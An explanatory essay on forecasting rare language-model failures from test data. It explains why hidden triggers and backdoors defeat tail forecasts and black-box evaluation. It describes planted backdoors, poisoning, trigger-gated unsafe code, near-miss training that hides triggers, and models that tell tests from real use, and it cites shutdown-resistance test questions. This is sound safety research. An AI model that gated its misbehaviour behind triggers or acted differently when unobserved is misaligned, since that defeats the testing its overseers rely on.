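# Why hidden triggers defeat forecasts of rare AI failures from test data

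## Rare failures, hidden triggers and the limits of testing

Before developers release a large language model, a program that writes text in answer to requests, they test it on sample requests and count the bad answers. The test is small compared with later use, so some failures will first appear after release. Researchers have looked for ways to predict these failures from test results. One method, the *tail forecast*, fits a smooth curve to the worst results of a small test and extends it to the size of the deployment. This can work when the worst cases in use are more extreme versions of the worst cases in the test. It can fail when the model has a hidden trigger, a specific cue that makes it behave badly, though it behaves well on nearly all inputs. If no test input contains the cue, the method fits the curve only to results from inputs where the model behaves well.

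### Thousands of tests, billions of uses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical test uses hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. ChatGPT alone was receiving over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Herald Business reported in *OpenAI reaches 1 billion users* that ChatGPT's audience had grown to one billion active users by July 2026.

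*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of incidents by multiplying the number of queries by the average probability of failure. A failure that occurs once in 10 million messages would have occurred about 250 times a day at ChatGPT's 2025 volume. A tester who ran 5,000 queries would have had roughly one chance in 2,000 of seeing it.

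A bigger test helps only in proportion to its size. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took real past conversations and had a not-yet-released model write the next reply. This gave them a far larger and more lifelike test than usual, and they analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all. They still warn that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to turn up a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million; the chance is a little under 10%.

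### Elicitation probability and the tail

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a safe answer one time and an unsafe answer the next. One safe answer is therefore weak evidence that later answers will be safe. A tester can learn more by sending the same query many times and recording how often the answer is unsafe. The *elicitation probability*, p, is the probability that one sampled answer to a fixed query shows the behaviour in question. For example, if a query asking for a login page yields unsafe code in 5 of 1,000 sampled answers, its p is about 0.005. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have a small but nonzero p, including queries that the model nearly always refuses. By estimating p, a tester can distinguish between queries that both produced safe answers when tried once but differ in how likely they are to produce unsafe ones.

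Now rank all the test queries by p. The few at the top form the upper *tail* of the distribution, much as the ten tallest people in a town of a thousand form the upper tail of its heights. Much of the risk in deployment usually sits there. *Extrapolation* means carrying a pattern beyond the range of the data, and here the pattern is how fast the highest p grows as the number of queries grows. With 1,000 test queries, for example, Jones and colleagues can measure how p rises from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1%, and from that rise they predict the top 0.001%, a level that about one query in 100,000 reaches. (The fit itself is a straight line through a transformed version of the ten highest values.)

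The method does not require the test to contain an actual failure. This makes it attractive, but it is also why it matters so much which queries were in the test.

### Two coding assistants

Suppose a company is about to release a coding assistant. It has m = 2,000 test requests and expects N = 10 million requests in deployment. It worries that the assistant will write unsafe code, such as a program with a hole that lets an intruder read the customer database. We can imagine two such assistants. The diffuse assistant writes unsafe code occasionally, with a probability that varies from request to request. The gated assistant writes it almost always when the request mentions a project called "heron-7" and almost never otherwise.

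| Kind of request | Share of requests | p, diffuse assistant | p, gated assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries built from user text | 0.1% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 million |
| Handling of uploaded files | 1% | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 100 million |
| Any request that mentions "heron-7" | 0.001% | 1 in 1 million | 98 in 100 |
| Everything else | about 98.9% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |

Each assistant writes an average of about one unsafe program per 100,000 requests across all requests, so each will write about a hundred in deployment. Both will very probably pass an ordinary test, because the expected number of unsafe programs is only 0.02 with one answer to each of the 2,000 test requests.

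The two assistants give different results when the company measures p. Suppose it draws 1,000 answers to every test request, 2 million in all. The diffuse assistant will produce about 20 unsafe programs. The two or so database requests in the test will account for half of them, and the twenty or so upload requests for most of the rest. This gives a forecaster a visible tail to extrapolate from. The gated assistant is unlikely to produce any unsafe programs unless one of the 2,000 requests happens to mention heron-7, which has a probability of about 2%. If none does, the expected number of unsafe programs in 2 million answers is again 0.02. Drawing more answers to the same requests would then help very little, because none of those requests contains the cue.

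The mention of heron-7 is a *trigger*, a specific cue in the input that switches a behaviour on. A trigger can also be a date, or a sign that the model is in real use and not in a test. A *gated behaviour* is one that the model shows when the trigger is present and almost never otherwise, such as the gated assistant's unsafe code. If somebody put the gated behaviour into the model through training or tampering, it is a *backdoor*. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a small model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one, but some of its training examples open with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and reward agreement with the user. Afterwards the model names the right capital about as often as before, unless the question begins with that phrase, when it agrees with the user's suggestion. Khilar points out that a tester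 would have to guess the phrase to find it by testing.

The gated assistant is a limiting case because it never misbehaves without its trigger, whereas actual backdoors can. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), researchers trained three models to pass on private data through their tools when certain words occurred together. The models did so in over 94% of queries with the trigger. With triggers of two or more words, they also did so in 0.1 to 0.3% of ordinary queries, or 5 to 15 of the 5,000 in the experiment. A test of a few thousand ordinary queries would probably have caught some of these cases. But testers can't count on this, since whoever builds a backdoor has good reason to make such cases rarer, and longer triggers did produce fewer of them.

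In the invented example, heron-7 is equally rare in the test and in deployment, and the test misses it by chance. A test can also miss a cue because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the kinds of input seen in tests and those seen in deployment. For example, the company tests in spring, and in autumn its customers connect a new payment tool that no test request mentioned. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events and seasonal habits among the causes. For the failures they tracked, the shift had a modest effect on forecasts. They estimate that, with a perfect copy of the production environment, the change in conversations between two releases would have made their worst forecast wrong by a factor of about 2.5. But that result concerns misbehaviour that was already present in ordinary traffic at measurable rates, whereas a date trigger can be absent from every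 test request and present in every request the day after.

### Where a gate can come from

Hidden triggers can come from an attacker's tampering, from researchers who deliberately train them in, or possibly from ordinary training that creates them by accident. Researchers have demonstrated the first two, but the third is disputed.

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means slipping doctored examples into the data a model learns from. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* describes a joint study by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which just 250 tampered documents were enough to create a backdoor. Larger models did not require more tampered documents, even though they had learned from much more clean text. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about coding agents,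 which can end up running an attacker's code because of poisoned datasets or poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model).

Someone with access to the stored model can plant a hidden trigger without training it. Microsoft researchers built such an attack, called Lazarus, by rewriting fewer than ten rarely active neurons. In one of their demonstrations, reported in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), a change of date during a routine task made the agent download and run hostile code. The altered model can behave normally in standard safety evaluations. Microsoft had not seen any attacker use the technique, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it happens.

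Researchers also build models with hidden triggers on purpose, because knowing the trigger lets them check whether a detection method works. The best-known are the "sleeper agents" of 2024. Some planted behaviours are harmless. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes Gaperon-8B, a model that switches from English to French when it meets a particular nine-token piece of Latin (a token is a word or part of one). For *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers trained models to respond to meanings rather than fixed strings. One model shows a political slant only when several conditions are met at once, including that the user claims an official federal affiliation. About 5% of the training examples paired the trigger with the unwanted answer, and an equal share came close to the trigger but had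 an ordinary answer. These near misses train the model to react only when the full trigger is present, which makes the trigger harder to find by trying similar inputs.

Researchers have deliberately built language models that misbehave only in response to a narrow trigger and otherwise seem normal, but this doesn't show how often such a trigger would form by itself. The most direct evidence on that comes from Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, then asked it questions unrelated to cooking. They saw no misaligned answers, their term for replies that are, for instance, malicious or deceptive, to the generic versions of the questions. When they gave the same questions a nautical setting, 8.7% of answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, as were 4.3% of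 answers to one who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. The training data contained no examples of the model misbehaving outside a recipe.

Their second experiment gave a stronger effect. They mixed insecure code into ordinary chat data, and GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers on the standard questions stayed below 0.4% in every mix up to 90% insecure code. But with only 20% insecure code, an instruction to format the answer as a Python string raised the rate to 22.3%. In a variant where the insecure code came first, prompts with code cues still drew misaligned answers after 10,000 further examples of good behaviour.

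It is unclear how far this carries over to the training of real products. Dubiński and colleagues call their own setup small-scale and artificial, and they used data that had been made harmful on purpose. Their gates are also much weaker than the invented assistant's 98%, and they vary a good deal with the model and the data. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated one of the experiments with a different model that had been trained on obvious lies, and found 3 misaligned answers out of 721. The repeat used only one training run and eight questions, and the original had also found a low rate for that combination, so the result does little to refute the original but does show that the effect can be close to zero.

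The more worrying version of the third origin is a model that comes out of ordinary training disposed to behave well under test and differently in real use. Such a model would have to tell the two apart, which GPT-5.2 can already do from transcripts. Williams and colleagues showed it transcripts of its own conversations and asked it to sort tests from real traffic. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, against 5.38% of those from real use, relying mostly on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. This result does not settle the disputed question of whether ordinary training ever ties harmful behaviour to such cues tightly enough that the behaviour appears only in real use.

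### The question for a forecaster

A forecast depends less on where a hidden trigger came from than on whether the tests activate it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) formalizes the problem with a model that computes a hidden yes-or-no variable from the input and acts on the result. If the feature that sets the variable is rare in tests and common in deployment, then black-box testing, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs, yields little information about the risk in deployment. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they leave distribution shift to later work. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that even under that assumption, the forecast can be too low when the test set happens to miss a rare kind of input on which the model fails often.

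A third invented assistant, the safe one, writes unsafe code once in 100 million requests of every kind, including those with heron-7. On any request without the cue, the safe assistant and the gated assistant have the same elicitation probability. A forecaster who works only from those probabilities has no basis for giving them different forecasts, yet over 10 million requests the gated assistant will write about 98 unsafe programs and the safe one most likely none. A tester can learn about behaviour with the cue from results on inputs without it only if something connects the two, such as a gate that opens slightly for inputs resembling the trigger, or a difference inside the model that is present even while the gate is shut.

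## Making a tail forecast and checking its assumptions

Jones and colleagues call their tail forecast the Gumbel-tail method, after a probability distribution that often describes the largest of many random values. The method extends a straight line through scores calculated from each test query's elicitation probability, p.

### From probabilities to a line

The *elicitation score*, written ψ, is −log(−log p), with natural logarithms. It ranks queries in the same order as p but stretches the scale at both ends. A p of 0.0006 gives a score of about −2.0, 0.37 gives about 0, and 0.99 gives about 4.6. Scores have no upper or lower limit, so a forecaster can extend a line through them as far as needed and still convert the result to a valid probability.

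The line relates each score to its *survival*, S, which is the share of queries that score higher. The method assumes that, for high scores,

log S = aψ + b,

where a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. In a test of m queries, the forecaster assigns the highest score a survival of 1/(m + 1), the second highest 2/(m + 1), and so on down to the tenth. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, inferred this convention from a figure in the original paper, which does not state it. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line to scattered points, then gives a and b.

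The score that one query in N exceeds has a survival of 1/N, so its log survival is −log N. Solving the equation for that score gives the forecast:

Q(N) = −(log N + b)/a.

Schwarzer and Niekum use this form. Jones and colleagues have −b instead of +b, which does not follow from their previous step and looks like a mistake.

Suppose a company measures p for 1,000 requests to a coding assistant. One request in 100 scores above −2.0, and one in 1,000 scores above −1.8. To keep the arithmetic short, we draw the line through only these two points. Then a is about −11.5 and b is about −27.6, and each tenfold increase in the number of requests raises the forecast by 0.2.

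| Number of requests | Score that one request in that number exceeds | Corresponding p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.0 | 0.0006 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −1.8 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000 | −1.6 | 0.007 |
| 100,000 | −1.4 | 0.017 |
| 1 million | −1.2 | 0.036 |
| 10 million | −1.0 | 0.066 |

So the company should expect the worst of a million requests to have a p of about 0.036, some fifteen times the highest level it measured. (Anyone who copied the misprinted sign into their code would get 0.97.)

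Small differences in the highest test scores change the forecast a lot. The forecast for a million requests would have been 0.066 if the one-in-1,000 score had been −1.75, and 0.017 if it had been −1.85. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, and Jones and colleagues list sensitivity to the particular test set as a limitation.

Measuring p takes more compute than any other step. A request with a p of 0.0006 yields about three unsafe answers in 5,000 samples, and the company would need that many samples for each of its 1,000 requests. Jones and colleagues avoided this sampling in most of their experiments by choosing one harmful sentence in advance and computing the model's probability of writing exactly that sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. A forecaster who must sample can stop early on requests that clearly won't reach the top ten.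 Importance sampling, which draws rare outputs more often and then corrects for the oversampling, might also help. The fit still needs ten requests with a measured p above zero, because a p of zero has no finite score.

### Why the tail might be straight

The case for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest of many observations. According to its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, the distribution of the highest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, approaches one of only three shapes as the number of draws grows, under fairly general conditions. The three shapes are the Fréchet, for draws with very heavy tails; the reverse Weibull, for many kinds of draws with a hard upper limit; and the Gumbel, for many familiar distributions, including the bell curve.

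A Gumbel variable stays below x with probability exp(−δ), where δ = exp(−(x − μ)/β), μ sets the location and β sets the spread. The survival probability, which is the chance of exceeding x, is 1 − exp(−δ). When x is large, δ is tiny and the survival probability is close to δ. Its log is therefore approximately −x/β + μ/β, a straight line in x with slope a = −1/β and intercept b = μ/β.

The theorem does not establish that elicitation scores belong with the Gumbel, so Jones and colleagues offer an analogy with the scaling laws of model training. The logarithm of a model's loss falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of the training effort grows. That loss is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the right text, so −log(−log p) is also the negative log of a loss. Trying more queries and keeping the worst one is a crude way of optimizing for the bad output, so the worst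 score might also be expected to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They present this as intuition, and the real support for the line has to come from how well it predicts.

### Three measures of risk

Once the forecaster has the line, it can answer three different questions about deployment.

*Worst-query risk* is the highest p among the N deployment queries. The forecast is Q(N) converted back to a probability, which is 0.036 for the company's first million requests.

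*Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold. To forecast it, the forecaster reads the line in the other direction, from a score to a survival. In the example, about one query in 23,000 would have a p above 0.01, or roughly 430 in 10 million. This measure suits a developer who worries about queries that routinely bring out the behaviour, since it doesn't count a single bad answer to an otherwise harmless query.

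*Aggregate risk* is the probability that at least one answer in the whole deployment is bad, when the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). Jones and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They draw N values of p, using the fitted line for the top 1/m of the distribution and the test results for the rest.

Aggregate risk can be close to 100% even when worst-query risk is low. A million requests would include about 10,000 from the company's top 1%, each with a p of at least 0.0006. Those alone would produce at least six unsafe programs on average. The chance of at least one is over 99%, even though the worst request would produce unsafe code less than 4% of the time. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. An attacker who kept trying could eventually get the harmful text without finding a query that reliably produced it.

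### Results on dangerous substances

The main experiments covered 19 dangerous substances, 10 chemical and 9 biological. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fine-tuned to be helpful without the usual safeguards wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out information about making or handling it. Jones and colleagues randomly split each pool of queries into small test sets and large deployment sets. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk in deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared each forecast with the true maximum. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

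The log-normal baseline, a simpler forecast used for comparison, fits a bell curve to all the test scores and calculates the expected maximum from it. It extrapolates from typical queries, whereas the tail forecast uses only the most extreme ones. The table gives the average size of the errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The last two rows come from a separate set of tests on misaligned actions.

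| Quantity forecast | Tail forecast | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, substances | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, substances (m = 1,000) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned actions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned actions | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The tail forecast did better in every row, but an average error of 1.7 is still a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three powers of ten on average. These errors are so large partly because the probability of one exact sentence can be minute, so a forecast can be wrong by a huge factor and still have a tiny absolute error. The average absolute errors were all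 below 0.02.

Larger tests made the forecasts more accurate. Averaged over the deployment sizes, the error fell from about 2.0 with 100 test queries to about 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline hardly improved. In the example that Jones and colleagues highlight, with 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten.

A forecast that is too low gives a developer false reassurance, so the direction of the errors matters. The tail forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased forecast would be too low about half the time, so the tail forecast tended to be too high in these experiments.

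The gap between the two methods was widest for behaviour frequency. These forecasts were also demanding, because Jones and colleagues made them only when fewer than one query in m exceeded the threshold, so a typical test would contain no such query. The baseline was wrong by a factor of thousands because it slightly underestimated the highest scores, and a small error in the score becomes an enormous error when estimating how many queries reach it.

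The results above used the probability of a fixed wording, but a real attacker would be happy with any correct answer. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a key term. They kept only the substances for which no query in a first batch had a p above 0.5. For deployments of up to 10,000 queries, the average error for worst-query risk was 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the deployment maximum would equal the test maximum gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about 3. When the highest p was below 0.5 in the test but rose above it in deployment, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. This is probably the most encouraging result in the paper, because it concerns the probability that a developer would care about.

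### Results on misaligned actions

The second set of tests involved no attacker. Developers often fit a model to a job, such as sales or medical advice, by giving it standing instructions called a system prompt, and some of these instructions might make it behave worse. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts across 21 domains and 15 tones, and combined them with 107 two-option questions about whether the model would seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. In one question, the model chooses between resisting and accepting a temporary shutdown for updates. Here p is the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet picks the misaligned option.

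The error in worst-query risk was 0.06 overall, far smaller than for the substances. It rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline, on the questions where no system prompt in the test had pushed p above 0.5. These are the questions where a developer would need a forecast. The two methods were about equally good when the score was an aggregate over ten questions. Jones and colleagues caution that the questions were synthetic and few, and that a model's choice between two options may not match what it does in open-ended work.

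They also used the forecast to decide whether to spend a fixed testing budget on many attack queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The goal was to find the single most effective query. The forecast picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. It was right 79% of the time when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. The forecasts were slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

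The experiments never extrapolated by more than about three powers of ten, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion deployment queries takes six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold because the extension is modest on a logarithmic scale. They could not check this, because doing so would require running the billion queries.

### Later tests and uses

Other researchers cannot easily repeat the substance experiments because the models are proprietary and, as Schwarzer and Niekum note, a replication would mean releasing material that could help someone do harm. Schwarzer and Niekum instead applied the method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and defined p as the probability that a model begins its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32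 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of 2,050 other prompts.

Forecasts in the original experiments tended to err the other way, on the side of caution. The two studies also differ in their models and in the behaviour they measured, so the type of prompt may not fully explain the difference. Still, real users' prompts are more varied than 100,000 queries that one model wrote from one set of instructions, and a varied pool is more likely to contain rare kinds of prompt that a small test misses. I expect a developer's own traffic to look more like WildChat than like those generated queries.

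*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a related calculation. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk below τ, then the chance that at least one of n independent queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The researchers estimated F from 30% of 7,725 harmful requests and reliably predicted the worst case in the remaining 70%, which served as the deployment set. But the deployment set was only a little over twice the size of the test set, and the 7,725 requests were 25 paraphrases each of 309 originals. A random split would put versions of nearly every original in both sets, making the prediction much easier than the one a developer faces.

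Researchers have mostly treated the tail forecast as one tool among several. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites it as the example of extrapolation, alongside methods that estimate a rare probability directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using a direct method to supply more precise values of p for the forecast's line. This would make p easier to measure, but the direct method in that paper estimates how often random inputs make a particular word the model's first choice, not the p of a fixed query.

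### What has to be true for the forecast to hold

The tail has to stay straight from the test to the deployment, and convergence to a Gumbel does not guarantee this. The maximum of many draws from a bell curve approaches a Gumbel, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the log survival of a bell curve keeps bending downwards, so a line fitted to one stretch will eventually predict scores that are too high. If the tail is heavier than the line, it bends the other way and the forecast is too low. Schwarzer and Niekum got forecasts that were too high when they applied the method to the length of a model's replies and to a classifier's toxicity ratings. They suspect that both quantities have a ceiling, which the line does not account for.

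The test also has to reach the tail that matters in deployment. The ten highest scores in a test of 100 queries represent the top tenth of the distribution, which may behave differently from the top thousandth. Jones and colleagues suggest that this is why their forecasts improved with larger tests. The problem is more serious when the test has no queries of the highest-scoring kind, as with the heron-7 requests.

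Finally, test and deployment queries have to come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing each test set and its deployment set from a single pool, and did not study shifts between the two. They hope past queries will often represent future ones, so that developers can build tests from earlier usage or a small trial release. But they acknowledge that a trial release cannot capture changes over time, that attackers adapt to the model, and that people put new models to new uses. They also suggest continuing to measure p after release and updating the forecast to make it less vulnerable to such changes.

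A forecaster can partly check whether the tail is straight by fitting the line to a random part of the test set and seeing whether it predicts the highest scores in the rest, or by refitting it with the top 20 or 50 scores instead of the top ten. Schwarzer and Niekum expect more points to improve the forecast when the tail is nearly straight, but warn that they can make it worse when the tail is curved or mixes different kinds of query. Both checks use only the test data, so with 2,000 queries they give no direct evidence about the one-in-a-million level. They also can't reveal that a kind of query is missing from the test set, because it is missing from every part of the set.

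## What a trigger does to the forecast

In the worked example, a line through the scores of 1,000 requests to a coding assistant gave a forecast of −1.2, or a p of 0.036, for the worst of a million requests. Suppose the same assistant has a trigger. One request in 100,000 mentions heron-7, and on those requests p is 0.99, which is a score of 4.6. The assistant behaves as before on all other requests. Unless one of the 1,000 test requests mentions heron-7, the company will measure the same scores and arrive at the same forecast.

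The line rises by 0.2 with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. Its value at one request in 100 is −2.0, so it needs 33 such increases to reach 4.6, which it does at one request in 10³⁵. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, a request that rare would come up about once in 10²³ years. The actual assistant reaches 4.6 whenever the cue appears, which is about ten times in a million requests.

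The trigger damages some kinds of forecast more than others. For behaviour frequency, the line puts the share of requests with a p above 0.5 at about one in 70 trillion, but the true share is one in 100,000. Aggregate risk hardly changes for this assistant, because it was already almost certain to write some unsafe code in a million requests. But for an assistant that writes unsafe code only once in 100 million ordinary requests, the heron-7 trigger raises the chance of doing so at least once in a million requests from 1% to nearly 100%.

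### The chance of missing the trigger

Schwarzer and Niekum work out how often a test will miss a rare kind of input that later turns up in deployment. Suppose that a share ε of all requests contains the trigger. The scores then follow a mixture of two distributions,

F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εF₁,

where F₀ describes the scores of requests without the trigger and F₁ the scores of requests with it. The probability that none of m independent test requests contains the trigger is (1 − ε)ᵐ. The probability that at least one of N deployment requests contains it is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. The two sets of requests are independent, so the probability of both is the product, which for small ε is close to

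e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−Nε)).

With m = 1,000, N = 1 million and ε = 1 in 100,000, this is 0.99. The table shows how it changes with the trigger frequency.

| Trigger frequency | Chance that the test misses it | Chance that deployment contains it | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | nearly 100% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | nearly 100% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | nearly 100% | 99% |
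| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 63% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 10% | 10% |

The forecaster is most exposed to triggers with a frequency between 1/N and 1/m. That range covers three powers of ten here, and it would cover six if the company extrapolated from 1,000 requests to a billion. The method is attractive because it can extrapolate far, but a longer extrapolation leaves more room for a trigger that appears in deployment and not in the test.

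At trigger frequencies around 1/m, the test may contain one or two requests with the trigger, and the fitted line becomes very unstable. Suppose that exactly one of the 1,000 test requests mentions heron-7 and that the rest of the top ten lie on the old line. The least-squares forecast for a million requests then rises from −1.2 to about 31. Neither forecast is close to 4.6. But a score of 31 converts to a p indistinguishable from 1, and by then the company has seen the failure and doesn't need the forecast to learn about it. If the trigger is much more common than 1/m, all ten of the top scores come from F₁ and the line describes the requests with the trigger.

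### Rank, curvature and occupancy

When the test misses the trigger, we can write down exactly what goes wrong. Let B be the highest deployment score among requests without the trigger and R the highest among requests with it. The highest score overall is B, plus the amount by which R exceeds B if it does. Subtracting this from the forecast Q gives

forecast error = (Q − B) − max(R − B, 0).

The part subtracted at the end is the *occupancy gap*. In the example, B is about −1.2 and R is 4.6, so the gap is 5.8. The part in the first brackets is the error the forecast would have had anyway. Schwarzer and Niekum divide it into a rank term, a curvature term, and a remainder that is small for many familiar tails.

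The rank term comes from not knowing how rare the top test requests are. The forecaster treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but the request that produced it might be one in 300 or one in 5,000. With ten points, these errors don't cancel out. They make the line rise too fast on average, so the forecast tends to be too high even when the true tail is straight. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate the average excess in units of the tail's local slope, which is the rise in score when requests become e (about 2.7) times rarer. The excess is about 1.5 units when the deployment is 100 times larger than the test and 2.3 units when it is 1,000 times larger. One unit in the worked example is 0.087, so the forecast for a million requests would be about 0.2 too high on average, as if the company had forecast for ten million. This bias may partly explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts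 for dangerous substances were too low only 34% of the time.

The curvature term is the error that occurs when the tail bends away from the line, and it can be positive or negative. For tails that approach a Gumbel distribution, it shrinks relative to the rank term as the test gets larger.

The rank term depends on F₀ only through the scale of its tail, while the curvature term depends on the tail's shape. Every test request provides some information about both. The occupancy gap, however, depends on F₁, and a test without the trigger contains no draws from F₁. The gap can make a forecast too low but never too high. In the example, the gap is 5.8 and the rank bias is 0.2. Because the gap is about thirty times larger, the method's usual tendency to err on the side of caution offers very little protection.

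### Why a better fit leaves the gap

Better statistics do not fix the problem, because all the scores still come from requests without the trigger. Using the top 50 or 100 scores instead of the top ten makes the line less noisy. A generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for tails, can reduce the curvature error because it has an extra parameter that lets the curve bend upwards, bend downwards or stop at a ceiling. But both methods use only draws from F₀, and those draws are the same whether F₁ is at 4.6 or does not exist.

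Uncertainty estimates have the same weakness. Jones and colleagues suggest adding them in later work, along with tests of whether the extreme-value distribution fits. A common way to get an interval is to resample the test requests many times and refit the line each time. But if none of the 1,000 requests mentions heron-7, no resampled set will either. The interval will show only how much the forecast for ordinary requests might vary, and it may be reassuringly narrow.

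Post-hoc calibration does sometimes help. The forecaster compares earlier forecasts with what later happened and learns a correction, such as raising each forecast by a fixed amount. Schwarzer and Niekum tried this in two experiments where a rare kind of input was usually missing from the test. It reduced the squared error by a factor of about six in one and by less in the other. The correction helped because the past cases contained the same rare kind of input, so the forecaster could estimate the typical shortfall. A company has no such record for a trigger it has never encountered. If it raised every forecast enough to cover a hypothetical trigger, it would forecast a p near 1 for every model, including safe ones.

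Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common inputs can predict the rare scores. They see this as a reason to change the model rather than the forecasting method.

### A limit on every test of random outputs

The problem goes beyond forecasting. Suppose that, for every request without the trigger, a safe model and a gated model have the same probability distribution over answers. A tester draws m requests at random, each with probability ε of containing the trigger, and samples as many answers to each as they like. The tester then applies any check that ends in either an alarm or no alarm. The check could be a tail forecast compared with a threshold, a goodness-of-fit test or a panel of experts reading the answers. Let α be the false-alarm rate, the probability of an alarm when the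 model is safe.

Let E be the event that no test request contains the trigger. The model has no influence on which requests the tester draws, so E is equally likely for both models. If E happens, everything the tester sees has the same distribution under both, and therefore

P(alarm and E, gated model) = P(alarm and E, safe model) ≤ α.

If E does not happen, the best that the tester can hope for is that the alarm always sounds. This adds at most the probability that some test request contains the trigger, which is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ and never more than mε. Adding the two cases gives

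P(alarm, gated model) ≤ α + mε.

With 1,000 requests, a trigger frequency of 1 in 100,000 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the check detects the gated model at most 6% of the time. A tester who ignored the answers and raised the alarm at random 5% of the time would do almost as well. The bound does not depend on the number of answers per request, so measuring p more precisely will not help.

So a good fit is almost no evidence against a gate. Suppose the company gave a gate like this a 1% probability before the test. If the test comes back clean and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line, the company should lower that probability only to about 0.99%. The line is good evidence about how the model behaves on ordinary requests, and the forecast for those requests may well be accurate.

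*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* contains a closely related bound for testers who want to estimate the risk itself. Let δ be the share of deployment requests that contain the trigger, which may differ from ε, its share in tests. Let L be the difference in average harm between requests with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any method of estimating deployment risk from m random test requests, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

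(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

The gate makes the gated model's risk δL higher than the safe model's. If the test misses the trigger, the tester reports the same figure for either model. That figure's distances from the two true risks add up to at least δL, so the average error is at least δL/2. (The published constant is half of this, so the bound is cautious.) For heron-7, δL is about 1 in 100,000, or about ten unsafe programs per million requests, all of them on requests that mention one project.

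### Triggers that are rare and triggers that are absent

The whole bound depends on ε, the trigger's frequency in the tests, and a small ε differs in practice from an ε of zero.

If heron-7 appears in one request in 100,000 in both tests and deployment, a larger test is more likely to include it, though the chance rises slowly. According to *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a tester needs ln(1/η)/ε random requests to include the trigger at least once with probability 1 − η, where ε is the trigger's frequency. For a 95% chance, that means about 300,000 requests, which is expensive but possible. One answer to each request would probably be enough, because the model nearly always misbehaves when the trigger is present.

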